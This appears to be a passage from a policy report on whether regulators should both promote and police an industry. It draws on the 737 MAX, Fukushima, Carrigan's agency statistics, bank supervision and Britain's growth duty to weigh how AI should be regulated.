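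The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, a public information page, promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks". The department has since proposed loosening a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, and described the proposal as in line with the order. The promise concerned the transition, so the proposal does not strictly break it but gives people reason to doubt that the merger is only about efficiency.

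The new agency could still separate safety from leasing internally. Its director has nine months from the order to finish designing it, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspections. If the head of safety can refuse a permit without consent from the head of leasing, the merger may change fairly little. If both need the director's approval, safety officials will depend on someone who also has lease sales to complete.

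### Aviation after 1996

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a dual mandate from its creation in 1958, to promote American aviation and to regulate its safety. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet was a fast-growing budget airline, the kind that the government's policy of increasing competition had encouraged.

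In February, FAA staff had written a memo suggesting that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its licence to fly, which would probably have grounded the airline, but the agency's leaders had not acted on it. After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña assured the public that ValuJet was safe, but in June the FAA shut the airline down. Accident investigators partly blamed the FAA for the deaths because it had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

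Peña asked Congress to make safety the FAA's only mission. In October 1996 Congress removed promotion from the agency's main list of duties and put safety first. But another provision still required the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who negotiated the bill presented the change largely as a response to public perceptions of a conflict. Congress did not create a new agency, move any staff or change how the FAA certified aircraft.

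Twenty-two years later, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual.

Boeing's own employees had done much of the work of certifying the plane. American law has long allowed the FAA to delegate inspections and tests to people in the industry, because it could never employ enough engineers to check everything itself. The FAA originally chose these people individually, but under a system it introduced in 2005, it could authorise a company to select and manage them. By the time of the crashes, around 1,500 Boeing employees were working in this role, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

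The House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how pilots would react and had withheld important information, and that the FAA's oversight had been badly inadequate. In one case, FAA engineers wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, but Boeing objected and FAA managers overruled the engineers. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might have around 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

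The FAA acted in many ways as one would expect of an agency with a duty to promote Boeing, even though promotion had been out of its main list of duties since 1996. Managers overruled their own experts, and the agency did not stop a danger it knew about. The pressure came instead from Boeing's race to compete with a new Airbus plane and from Congress, which had repeatedly pushed the FAA to delegate more in order to speed up certification. Congress did so again in a law that took effect three weeks before the first crash.

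The MAX is therefore good evidence that changing the statute is not enough. It is weaker evidence against structural separation, which the United States never tried here, since the same agency kept its staff and its working relationship with Boeing. The agency also relied on Boeing's engineers, and an agency that relies on a company's engineers, whatever its mandate, will probably not find out if the company hides what its software does.

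Congress tightened the delegation system in December 2020, giving the FAA more say over who could act on its behalf and forbidding companies to pressure those people. When a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar planes within a day and stopped Boeing from increasing production. The FAA's duties were essentially the same as in 2018, but its leaders now had much more to fear from appearing soft on Boeing.

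### Japan's nuclear regulators

From 2001, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA officials typically moved to another post in the ministry after a few years, so an inspector who delayed a reactor might soon work for someone who had wanted it running.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Later that year, it emerged that officials at NISA, the nuclear regulator, had asked power companies to fill public meetings with supporters of nuclear power. This is strong evidence that promotion had influenced the regulator's conduct. Nobody found safety officials at MMS doing anything similar.

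In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but NISA had not ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against that risk. The commission found that the regulators had lacked expertise as well as independence, and it warned that replacing people or renaming agencies would not solve the problem.

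The government had already decided in August 2011 to merge NISA with an advisory body and move the combined regulator to the environment ministry, as Carrigan describes. Parliament went further and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make its decisions independently. Most of its first staff came from NISA, just as the new US organisation in 1975 began largely with its predecessor's employees.

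The staffing rules were meant to deal with this. A "no-return" rule barred officials who joined the authority from going back to the ministries that promoted nuclear power, though most staff could claim exceptions for the first five years. The government also decided not to appoint commissioners who had recently worked for nuclear companies. Dewatripont and colleagues' work on careers suggests why the no-return rule might matter more than moving the regulator out of the trade ministry. An official who can never return to that ministry has less to gain from pleasing it. But the rule may also make it harder for the authority to attract people who know how reactors work.

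The new regulator was much stricter. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and all of them eventually shut down. In July 2013 the authority introduced tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and required every reactor to meet them before restarting. The first restarted in August 2015, and only 14 had done so by the end of 2024. In November 2024 the authority refused an application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga.

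Supporters of nuclear power regard this as over-caution. The company that owns the Tomari plant in Hokkaido applied to restart a reactor there in July 2013 and waited twelve years for approval. Meanwhile, Japan burned more imported gas and coal, which cost money and polluted the air. But the authority's approval did not guarantee that a reactor would run. It approved two reactors at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2017, and neither restarted for the next eight years, partly because the local governor had not agreed and partly because the authority had found serious security lapses there. Judges also stopped some reactors that the authority had approved. As with the NRC, slow restarts do not by themselves show that the rules were too strict, especially in a country with so many earthquakes.

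The separation has since weakened a little. After the Fukushima accident, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years that the authority had to approve. In 2023 a new law returned control over how long reactors can operate to the trade ministry, which promotes nuclear power. The law also let reactors run past 60 years by not counting some of the time they had spent shut down. The authority still has to check ageing reactors at least every ten years and can refuse to let them continue. Its commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwata, objected that no new scientific finding justified it.

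### The cases that nobody investigates

Researchers and journalists know so much about MMS and NISA because both agencies failed disastrously. After a disaster, investigators search an agency's files for anything that might explain it, and if the agency also promoted the industry, they are likely to find a conflict of interest. Nobody searches the files of an agency with a dual mandate and a good record in the same way. Carrigan makes this point about his own starting cases, which include MMS, NISA and the Federal Reserve. Those cases cannot show whether dual mandates usually lead to failure or whether these agencies were unusual.

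To tell whether a dual mandate raises the risk of disaster, one would need to know how often disasters happen with and without one. Disasters have occurred under agencies with a dual mandate and under agencies without one, and some agencies of each kind have avoided them.

| | Major disaster | No comparable disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and safety together | MMS in 2010, NISA in 2011 | The US Office of Commercial Space Transportation |
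| Promotion removed or in another body | The NRC in 1979, the FAA in 2018 and 2019 | The US offshore safety bureau from 2011 to 2026, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority since 2012 |

The right-hand column is less reassuring than it looks, because disasters are rare. MMS would have been in the top right cell until April 2010. Offshore operations spilled almost 380,000 barrels of oil between 1965 and 1970, when two agencies divided oversight, and about 10,000 between 1992 and 1997, when MMS was in charge. Better equipment probably explains much of the improvement, but someone comparing the periods in 2009 could easily have concluded that combining the tasks had made drilling safer. Flying in the United States also became far safer between 1958 and 1996, while the FAA had its dual mandate.

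The Office of Commercial Space Transportation is a useful test case because the law gives it conflicting duties. Congress created its role in 1984 and directed it both to protect the public from private rocket launches and to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" them. It has been part of the FAA since 1995, and it kept its duty to promote launches when Congress removed promotion from the FAA's duties a year later. In its first forty years, no launch it licensed killed or seriously injured a member of the public.

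This counts against the view that a dual mandate always ends badly. But most rockets launch over the sea from sparsely populated places, which would keep the public fairly safe under almost any regulator. Congress has also barred the office from writing most rules to protect the people on board. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight, killing one of its two pilots. Investigators found that pressure to approve such flights quickly had made the office's review less thorough.

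## Statistical comparisons of agencies with one task and with several

In his work on the Minerals Management Service, Carrigan also compared 144 American federal agencies, including ones where nothing had gone wrong, to see whether agencies that combine regulation with other tasks generally do badly.

### How Carrigan scored the agencies

Carrigan's scores come from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which President George W. Bush's budget office used to rate nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Budget officials worked out each rating with the agency that ran the programme, and the agency could appeal. Half of the grade depended on whether the programme had achieved its goals. He used only this half, on a scale from 0 to 100, because the rest covered things like planning and management, which a programme can do well while achieving little.

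Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to the agencies that ran them and gave each agency an average score in which expensive programmes counted for more. The ratings also listed each programme's type, such as research, loans, grants or regulation. He classed an agency as mixed if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
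|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies scored 9 points lower than the other two groups combined, which averaged 56.9. After Carrigan allowed for the agencies' budgets and political leanings, the gap was 9.5 points. It was also 9.5 points when he compared agencies only with others in the same department, so it does not simply reflect differences between departments. Given his margins of error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points.

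Scores varied a lot within each group, so a randomly chosen mixed agency would still outscore a randomly chosen agency from the other group more than a third of the time. The Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's later book overstates the gap by reporting that mixed agencies scored 32% lower than other regulators. On the averages above, they scored 24% lower, and 32% is how much higher the pure regulators scored than the mixed agencies.

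Carrigan found that mixed agencies did about as well on their regulatory programmes, averaging 49.0, as on the rest, averaging 48.2, whereas critics of dual mandates usually say that regulation suffers while the other task does well. Mixed agencies that spent more of their budget on regulation did no better or worse overall. These results fit poorly with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, in which effort moves from one task to the other. They fit better with the theory of Dewatripont and colleagues, who expect officials with several missions to put in less effort altogether. But these are averages over 38 agencies, some of which could have neglected regulation while others neglected everything else.

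Combining tasks might cause problems whether or not one of them is regulation. Carrigan tested six other kinds of programme and found a clear penalty for only one, with agencies that combined direct government services with other work scoring 11 points lower. He concludes that mixing tasks is not harmful in general, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Agencies that combined lending with other work scored 7.7 points lower, an estimate so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or twice as large.

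### What the scores leave out

Carrigan's "mixed" category covers much more than agencies with a dual mandate. It would include an agency that regulated one industry and paid for research on an unrelated subject. The 9.5 points are therefore an average over combinations that conflict badly and others that probably do not conflict at all.

There were also only 11 pure regulators, the most relevant comparison for a government considering a separate safety regulator. They scored 15 points more than the mixed agencies, but with so few of them, the scores are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 1 to 30 points.

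The ratings also favoured conservative agencies. The political distance between the Department of Labor and the more conservative Department of the Interior corresponded to a difference of about 11 points, which is more than the estimated effect of mixing tasks. Carrigan adjusted for this with a survey of experts, but the survey often rated only whole departments, so an office that protects pensions and one that inspects mines got the same political score. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* (Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan, 2011) found that managers in liberal agencies were more likely to say that the reviews took a lot of time and effort, partly because these agencies tended to run regulatory programmes, which were more work to review. This extra work probably does not explain Carrigan's result, because the agencies that only regulated had the highest ratings.

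A more serious problem is how the scores defined success. Heinrich (2012) examined the evidence that programmes submitted and found that most of it was internal and qualitative. Programmes with no quantitative evidence got significantly lower scores. A safety programme could therefore lose points because nobody can count the accidents it prevented. Yet it could score well by meeting targets for inspections completed or rules issued, even shortly before a disaster. The scores are also poor at detecting over-caution. The Cato Institute's reviewer points out that a regulator which efficiently destroyed an industry might have scored highly.

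Finally, governments do not assign tasks at random. Carrigan argues that if poor performance affects structure, his estimate is too low, because governments break up the worst mixed agencies and leave the better ones in the data. That is a fair answer to one objection, but legislators may also give several tasks to one agency because the subject is complicated and the tasks are hard to separate, as with drilling on the seabed. Such an agency might score badly because its work is difficult, and two agencies doing the same work might score just as badly.

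### Supporting and restraining the same target

Carrigan first looked for an explanation in staff survey responses. In 2006 and 2008, more than 200,000 federal employees answered a government survey that asked, among other things, whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities. Staff at mixed agencies were a little less sure, as the table shows, and agencies whose staff were less sure had lower scores.

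This measure of goal ambiguity explains only about a seventh of the penalty for mixing tasks, which fell from 9.5 points to 8.2 when Carrigan added the measure to his analysis. It explained none of the penalty when he compared agencies within the same department. The survey question may be too blunt, since an employee can know the agency's goals exactly and still find them impossible to reconcile. However, the penalty stayed between 7.7 and 8.7 points when Carrigan tried two other measures of clarity from the same survey.

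His 2018 article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, attributes the problem largely to agencies having to support and restrain the same target. Their staff are less certain of the agency's priorities, which explains part of the problem.

One of Carrigan's examples is the Social Security Administration, whose employees had seen themselves as advocates for the people who received benefits. When the agency also began evaluating disability claims, they had to turn some people down, and the new task nearly tore the agency apart. The old Immigration and Naturalization Service, where morale was low, had a similar problem because it was supposed to keep illegal immigrants out while making it easier for farms to bring in foreign workers.

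Neither agency was promoting an industry, and the article is not about AI. But a government that wants both a bigger AI industry and safe AI may have to help a developer sell its models and also make it delay their release. Promoting AI only among its users, such as hospitals and small manufacturers, would not fully avoid the conflict, because many of them would use the large developers' models and would complain if a new one were delayed.

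The article warns that the usual remedies can also do harm, and it does not recommend splitting every agency that has this problem. If managers rank the goals, staff may neglect the lowest, and if managers put the conflicting missions in different parts of the organisation, those parts may fail to coordinate. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) makes the same case with a formal model like the one in Carrigan's earlier work. An AI testing unit that discovered a dangerous ability in a model would need to tell the officials who were about to help the model's developer expand, but if the unit had its own managers, computer systems and secrecy rules, it might tell them late or not at all.

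### Central banks that also supervise banks

Banking allows a comparison between countries, because some central banks supervise commercial banks and others leave this to a separate agency. Economists worry that a central bank that also supervises banks might keep interest rates too low. Higher rates bring down inflation but can hurt weak banks, and the Cleveland Fed's *Combining Bank Supervision and Monetary Policy* (1996) explains that a central bank with supervisory powers might hesitate to raise them. It would also have its own reputation to protect, since voters may treat a bank failure as proof of poor supervision. The conflict would then mainly harm monetary policy rather than supervision.

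In the best-known early study, *Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?* (1995), Goodhart and Schoenmaker surveyed 104 bank failures in several countries. They observed that governments were increasingly using taxpayers' money to rescue banks. They thought this strengthened the case for giving supervision to a government agency, because whoever pays for a rescue will want control over the supervisor. But they doubted that complete separation was possible, because a failing bank may need cash within hours and usually only the central bank can provide it.

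An earlier version, *Institutional Separation Between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies* (Goodhart and Schoenmaker, 1993), describes the sample in more detail. The sample covered 90 bank failures in 22 countries, mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s. The authorities rescued 62 of these banks. About half of the countries combined the supervisory and monetary functions and half separated them, with no obvious difference between the two groups beyond national tradition. Countries close to Germany tended to separate the functions, while countries close to Britain tended to combine them.

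The survey cannot show which arrangement prevents more failures, because it contains only banks that failed. The two economists collected their cases from the financial press and a rating agency's reports, and they admit they missed many small failures, especially in the United States. The paper is more useful for its examples and its arguments about cause. It describes a coordination failure in Denmark of the sort Carrigan warns about. The central bank lent money to a struggling bank, and the separate supervisor then closed that bank, apparently without consulting the central bank.

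Comparisons of this kind can easily mislead. The economist Heller found in 1991 that inflation was higher in countries where the central bank supervised banks. Goodhart and Schoenmaker suggest that political independence might explain the difference. Where the finance ministry set interest rates, central bankers may have put more energy into supervision because it was one of the few areas they still controlled. Those countries would also have higher inflation because politicians ran monetary policy, not because the central bank supervised banks. The two economists judged that political pressure had distorted interest rates in Britain far more than concern about the health of banks had.

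A much broader comparison, *The architecture of supervision* (2019), covered a large global set of countries and found no sign that those combining the functions had less stable prices or a less stable financial system. It describes advantages of a large central supervisor, which knows more about the whole banking system and gives banks fewer chances to play one supervisor off against another. In *Should Monetary Policy be Separated From Banking Supervision?*, a note for the European Union, Whelan (2012) likewise called the arguments for separation weak and thought the financial crisis had decisively strengthened the case for central banks as supervisors.

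There are two reasons to be careful with the 2019 result. First, countries often change who supervises banks in response to crises, so a country's structure may be a result of past instability as well as a cause of later stability. Britain, for example, took supervision away from the Bank of England in the late 1990s and gave it back after the financial crisis. Second, a central bank has a strong interest in sound banks whatever its other tasks, because it may have to lend to them in a panic, whereas an industry ministry does not have to spend its own money when an AI model causes harm.

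### The size of the effect

Carrigan's 9.5-point penalty is about half of the typical spread between agencies, a moderate effect by statistical convention. His 2018 article implies that the penalty is bigger where an agency must support and restrain the same firms, though the central bank research suggests that even overlapping tasks can coexist without obvious damage. A reasonable guess is that an AI agency with a dual mandate would meet its goals somewhat less often than a focused one, on both promotion and safety. Good managers could probably make up the difference at a particular agency.

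These comparisons are weak evidence about disasters. Suppose that mixing tasks doubled the risk of a major disaster, from one in 200 years at each pure regulator to one in 100 years at each mixed agency. Over the seven years of the ratings, the 38 mixed agencies could have expected two or three disasters in total. The 11 pure regulators would most likely have had none, even at the higher rate. So even a complete record of accidents in those years could not have shown whether mixing tasks doubled the risk.

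## The British duty on regulators to consider growth

A government that has separated safety regulation from promotion can later give some of the promotional work back to the regulator, as Britain has done on a large scale. Since 2017, a legal duty to consider economic growth has applied to the bodies that regulate nuclear plants, drinking water, fertility clinics and sports grounds, and to the offices that hallmark gold. The duty matters for AI because Britain has no AI regulator. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors, and most of them have a duty of this kind.

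### What "have regard" requires

The coalition government proposed the duty in 2013. Oliver Letwin, the minister for government policy, called it "probably the single most important clause" in the government's deregulation bill, according to a Lords debate in Hansard (2014), the official record of Parliament. The bill became law as the Deregulation Act in 2015, but it did not list the regulators the duty would cover. Ministers named them by order, and the duty took effect on 29 March 2017.

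A regulator under the duty must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when it carries out the functions that ministers have listed. In particular, it must consider the importance for growth of acting only when needed and proportionately.

Suppose an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, finds a warehouse robot that could crush someone. Closing the warehouse for a week would lose the company a large order. The growth duty requires the inspector to consider that cost and whether a smaller step, such as a fence around the robot, would be enough. If not, the inspector can still close the warehouse. If the HSE never considered growth, the company could challenge the decision in court. Judges would check that the HSE had considered growth, but they would generally let it decide how much weight growth deserved. *Regulating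 for growth* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, notes that the duty does not require regulators to make decisions that promote growth.

Much of the duty was not new, because regulators were already supposed to act proportionately under a 2014 code. The duty added growth as a reason for restraint.

In May 2024 the government extended the duty to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate communications, energy and water. It also issued new guidance listing seven drivers of growth, including innovation, skills, trade and environmental sustainability. With a list that long, a regulator could describe almost any decision as good for growth. Some regulators told the Audit Office that they contribute to growth by enforcing standards and maintaining trust in their industries, which is close to the Singaporean minister's argument about aviation.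 Under the guidance, the duty does not excuse firms that break the rules.

### The plan for a stronger duty

In October 2025 the business secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a stronger duty, a public dashboard of regulators' performance and independent reviews of key regulators (UK government, *Growth placed at the heart of regulators' remit*). In May 2026 the government included a Regulating for Growth Bill in its programme of new laws. The bill would let ministers issue "strategic steers" that define what growth means for each regulator, and would require regulators to report on what they had done (UK government, *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes*, 2026).

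The briefing notes are unclear about which aim would come first. On one page, leading regulators, such as the HSE and the Environment Agency, would get a mandate "to prioritise growth" without undermining their core functions. On the next, regulators must "continue to prioritise their core duties", and an inspector cannot easily put both first. Regulation Tomorrow's *Regulation action plan progress report July 2026* (2026) summarises a July progress report in which regulators actively support growth "alongside" their core responsibilities, which does not settle the question either.

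The stronger duty was still a plan in the autumn. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), published in September, gave 2027 as the expected date for another part of the bill to be ready for use and did not mention the duty. In November the Chancellor, John Healey, revived an old unit for cutting red tape, the Better Regulation Executive, and gave it an outside chair to challenge departments and regulators, according to ABC Money's *William Sargent becomes chair of Better Regulation Executive* (2026). Regulators were apparently still working under the duty's 2015 wording at the end of the year.

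| Duty | Who has it | What the regulator must do | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth duty | About 60 regulators, including the HSE and the Environment Agency | Consider the desirability of promoting growth | In force since 2017 |
| Competitiveness and growth objective | The two main financial regulators | Advance competitiveness and growth as far as reasonably possible, after their main objectives | In force since 2023 |
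| Innovation duty | The Information Commissioner's Office | Consider innovation and competition where relevant | Passed in 2025 |
| Stronger growth duty | A list of leading regulators | Actively support growth, with steers from ministers | Planned |

### How the duties reach AI

In January 2026 the government's technology and business departments wrote to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on its progress every year (DSIT and DBT, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, 2026). They include the HSE, the medicines regulator and Ofsted, which inspects schools. Ofcom is not among them, although it enforces the online safety law that covers some AI chatbots.

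A letter has less legal force than a statute, but a regulator that depends on ministers for its budget and the choice of its next chair is unlikely to ignore a letter from them. The word "safe" gives a cautious regulator some discretion, since its plan could consist largely of testing. The regulator could also fill its yearly reports with guidance and pilot schemes without saying how many unsafe products it had stopped.

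The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. In addition to the growth duty, it has a duty under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to consider the desirability of promoting innovation and competition where they are relevant to its work. An official deciding whether a company may train a model on people's medical records would therefore have to consider how the model could help patients. But the ICO's principal objective is still to protect personal data, and the act also requires it to consider that children may be less aware of the risks. Having to weigh innovation as well may improve the decisions of a regulator that previously ignored the value of new products.

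The Regulating for Growth Bill would go further by letting ministers relax or suspend existing laws for trials of new products, which the government calls sandboxes. The government is exploring AI sandboxes that would cover several sectors at once. If a trial succeeded, it could quickly make the change permanent. In the notes, the government promises strict safeguards, but much would depend on who decided whether a trial had succeeded.

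The growth duty does not apply to AISI's testing of the most advanced models, because AISI is not a regulator. The Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a Commons committee has called for a separate regulator with legal powers. If Parliament created one, ministers could probably add it by order to the list of regulators the growth duty covers.

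### From a goal to enforcement at the aviation regulator

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates the safety of British aviation, shows how a growth goal can influence a regulator's daily work. It has published a yearly report on the growth duty since 2023. The UK government's *Growth Goals 26/27* sets out what the CAA and 15 other regulators should each achieve in the year from April 2026.

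The CAA's modest AI goal was to try out AI in some of its own work, such as writing exam questions and analysing reports of safety incidents, and to give the industry initial guidance on using AI in aviation by spring 2027. An airline or manufacturer that wanted to put AI in a cockpit would still need approval under the existing safety rules, which the CAA would enforce as before.

The drone goal puts more pressure on staff. The government wants drones to fly routinely beyond their operators' sight, for instance to carry medical samples between hospitals. To do this, an operator has to assess the risks and apply to the CAA for permission. The goal includes predictable timelines, quicker approvals and a coordinated approach that "maximises the likelihood of approvals". The CAA must report regularly and is expected to make "demonstrable progress" within six months. Grant agreements would include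 more specific milestones, so some of the CAA's money could depend on meeting them.

The regulator could maximise approvals by helping applicants understand the requirements, so that fewer send in bad applications. This would probably do a lot of good, because many drone companies are small and new to aviation. But the regulator could also maximise approvals by accepting weaker applications. Both approaches would look equally successful against the published goal, which measures speed and approvals but not near misses.

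After it has approved a flight, the CAA can inspect the operator, add conditions, or suspend or withdraw the permission. The drone goal hardly affects this stage. The main exception is a new authority to check that drones on sale meet the required standards, which the CAA was due to have working by the end of 2026. Suspending an operator's permission therefore doesn't break any growth target, but it would make one of the CAA's promised services less reliable, and a manager who has to report progress to the transport department would notice. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict trouble here, because approvals are easy to count and safety is hard to measure. So far, though, there seems to be no public case of the CAA sparing a drone operator because of the goal.

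### What the National Audit Office found

The National Audit Office examined the two departments in charge of the policy, interviewed regulators and surveyed them in July and August 2025. Identifying the regulators under the duty was difficult. The business department listed 62 that it thought were covered, but ten replied that they were not and one no longer existed.

Of the 56 regulators that took part in the survey, 40 had done something differently because of the duty.

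| What the regulator did because of the duty | Share of the 40 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board meetings | 60% | 24 |
| Changed its governance | 38% | 15 |
| Changed decision-making criteria or internal reporting | 35% | 14 |
| Started a new activity | 35% | 14 |
| Introduced training | 35% | 14 |
| Published reports on the duty | 33% | 13 |
| Set up a new team | 15% | 6 |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% | 5 |
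| Stopped an activity | 8% | 3 |

Only about five regulators reported making different decisions after eight years of the duty. The Audit Office did not check whether any of the changes worked, and regulators who knew that ministers wanted growth had some reason to exaggerate them. They had less reason to say that they had become too lenient, so the survey would probably have missed weaker enforcement.

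Most of the examples the regulators gave are hard to object to. The ICO built an online tool that helps small firms write privacy notices, and about 6,000 businesses had used it by March 2025. The ICO estimates that the tool saved them £2.93 million in a year. Ofgem said that the duty contributed to its decision to bring forward £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission. But Ofgem also wanted new lines for other reasons, so nobody can tell how much of the investment resulted from the duty.

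The auditors could not conclude whether the duty had affected growth, because the government had no data. Ministers have had the power since 2016 to make regulators report on the duty every year, but they have never used it. Between 2017 and 2023, the business department did not monitor the duty at all. When it asked for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 of 60 regulators sent complete ones. Regulators appeared before parliamentary select committees 1,084 times between 2013 and 2025, but only four hearings covered the duty.

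Better records might not have settled the matter either. The duty began on the same day for nearly every regulator, so there were few similar regulators without it to use as a comparison. Brexit, a pandemic and an energy crisis also hit the British economy in those years, and any effect of the duty would have been tiny beside theirs.

### The financial regulators' objective

The growth duty does not cover the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave, or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that makes sure banks and insurers are sound. Since August 2023, both have instead had a secondary objective that is considerably more demanding, because they must advance it rather than just consider it. They must help the British economy, and its financial industry in particular, to compete internationally and grow, as far as they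 can while meeting their main objectives.

The new objective has had visible effects. In September 2025 the PRA proposed to scrap 37 of the forms that banks fill in, which would save them about £26 million a year. The PRA said the forms did not contribute much to its supervision, and if so, nobody loses any protection. Its decision in January 2025 to delay new bank capital rules by a year, to 2027, was more serious. The PRA delayed them because it was unclear when the United States would adopt its version, and it cited competitiveness and growth among its reasons. Capital protects a bank's depositors against losses, so in this case the objective helped to postpone a safety rule. The delay may have been reasonable, since British banks already held a lot of capital, but critics of such objectives had predicted this kind of effect.

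Britain had earlier placed a similar duty on the Financial Services Authority, which from its creation had to have regard to the country's competitive position. After the 2008 crisis, the Treasury thought that excessive concern for competitiveness was one reason regulation had failed, and Parliament dropped the requirement when it abolished the authority. But ministers had also been pressing for light regulation before the crisis, and regulators in other countries missed the same dangers without having such a requirement. The requirement may have done little more than reflect the attitudes of the period.

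Smakman and Davies drew partly on this history when they advised against giving AI regulators such secondary aims. They asked outside experts to write case studies of medicines, finance and climate policy, each based on dozens of interviews and workshops, and then looked for common lessons. Their conclusions are therefore informed judgement rather than measurement. The study appeared in October 2024, when the financial regulators' new objective was only 14 months old, so there was little evidence of its long-term effects. Smakman and Davies acknowledge that patients may benefit from getting a new drug sooner, so speed is not only a concession to the industry.

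As well as advising on aims, they want AI regulators to have secure funding and legal powers, and they think regulators or independent bodies, not AI companies, should lead the design of safety tests. With those protections, a regulator might cope quite well with a growth duty that it would otherwise be poorly placed to resist.

### Over-caution, weak enforcement and growth

The government argues that regulators have been too cautious and that their caution harms the public. In its briefing notes, it uses AI in hospitals as an example. In one year, nearly 750,000 patients' scans waited more than four weeks for a report, and each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about 10%. AI tools could help radiologists read scans sooner. If a regulator took a year longer than necessary to approve a good tool, some patients would die because of the delay.

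This is a serious argument, but the notes do not show that regulators caused the backlog or name a good tool that a regulator held up. They attribute the backlog to demand for scans, which is growing by about 7% a year while the number of radiologists grows by 3.9%. They also explain that existing law limits how far the medicines regulator can speed up its reviews of new products. A duty to consider growth would not change that law, although a sandbox might.

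Critics worry that the duty could weaken enforcement. A firm that faces a penalty can now complain that the regulator gave too little thought to growth, and a regulator short of lawyers may prefer to settle. Regulators also told the Audit Office that resources were one of the two main obstacles to carrying out the duty, so the time officials spend on growth plans probably comes at the expense of other work, possibly inspections. These problems are plausible, but nobody has measured them or the duty's benefits.

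Parliament's own reports are more concerned that ministers have not been honest about risk. The Audit Office found that the Treasury and the business department wanted regulators to be less cautious but had not asked other departments how much more risk they would accept. The FCA gives the example of mortgages. If it relaxes the tests that borrowers must pass, more people can buy homes but more will also lose them, so someone has to decide how many repossessions are acceptable.

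In *Time is money: How regulators can support growth* (2026), the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee called on the government to give clear guidance on these trade-offs. It supported faster decisions and wanted ministers to provide "political cover" when they asked a regulator to take more risk. This would probably work better than the growth duty, because cautious officials mostly fear blame. It could also be more dangerous, because it makes accidents matter less to the officials who are supposed to prevent them. In the earlier threshold formula, the duty makes officials accept more risk by raising the share of the benefit they feel, while political cover does so by lowering the share of the loss they feel.

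People who want freer markets object instead that the duty does not produce growth. They argue that most of the cost of regulation comes from laws that ministers pass, which a regulator cannot repeal however much regard it has to growth. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, a paper for King's College London, make a similar diagnosis, although they think regulation done well is necessary. They argue that departments are under constant pressure to make new rules, and that the costs fall on businesses and the public rather than on the departments' own budgets. They therefore want the government to measure the full cost of regulation and stop it from rising.

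The Audit Office's figures mostly support this objection. The government claimed to have cut regulatory costs by £10 billion between 2010 and 2015, and over 90% of that came from ten changes, such as lighter audit requirements for small companies. From December 2019 to August 2023, while the growth duty was in force, new regulations raised the direct costs of business by £17 billion a year. This shows that a duty on regulators can achieve little while ministers are adding rules. Some of those regulations also brought large benefits, such as better-insulated homes, so the added cost does not show that they were mistakes.

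The objection is less convincing when applied to speed, which regulators partly control. The NRC recently finished one technical review nine months early. If the growth duty led British regulators to speed up their work in a similar way, firms would benefit without any change in the law.

### Pressure without a duty

In January 2025 ministers forced out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), less than halfway through his five-year term. The CMA can block mergers and has new powers over large technology firms. The Chancellor at the time, Rachel Reeves, said the job needed somebody who shared the government's strategic direction. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, used to run Amazon's British business.

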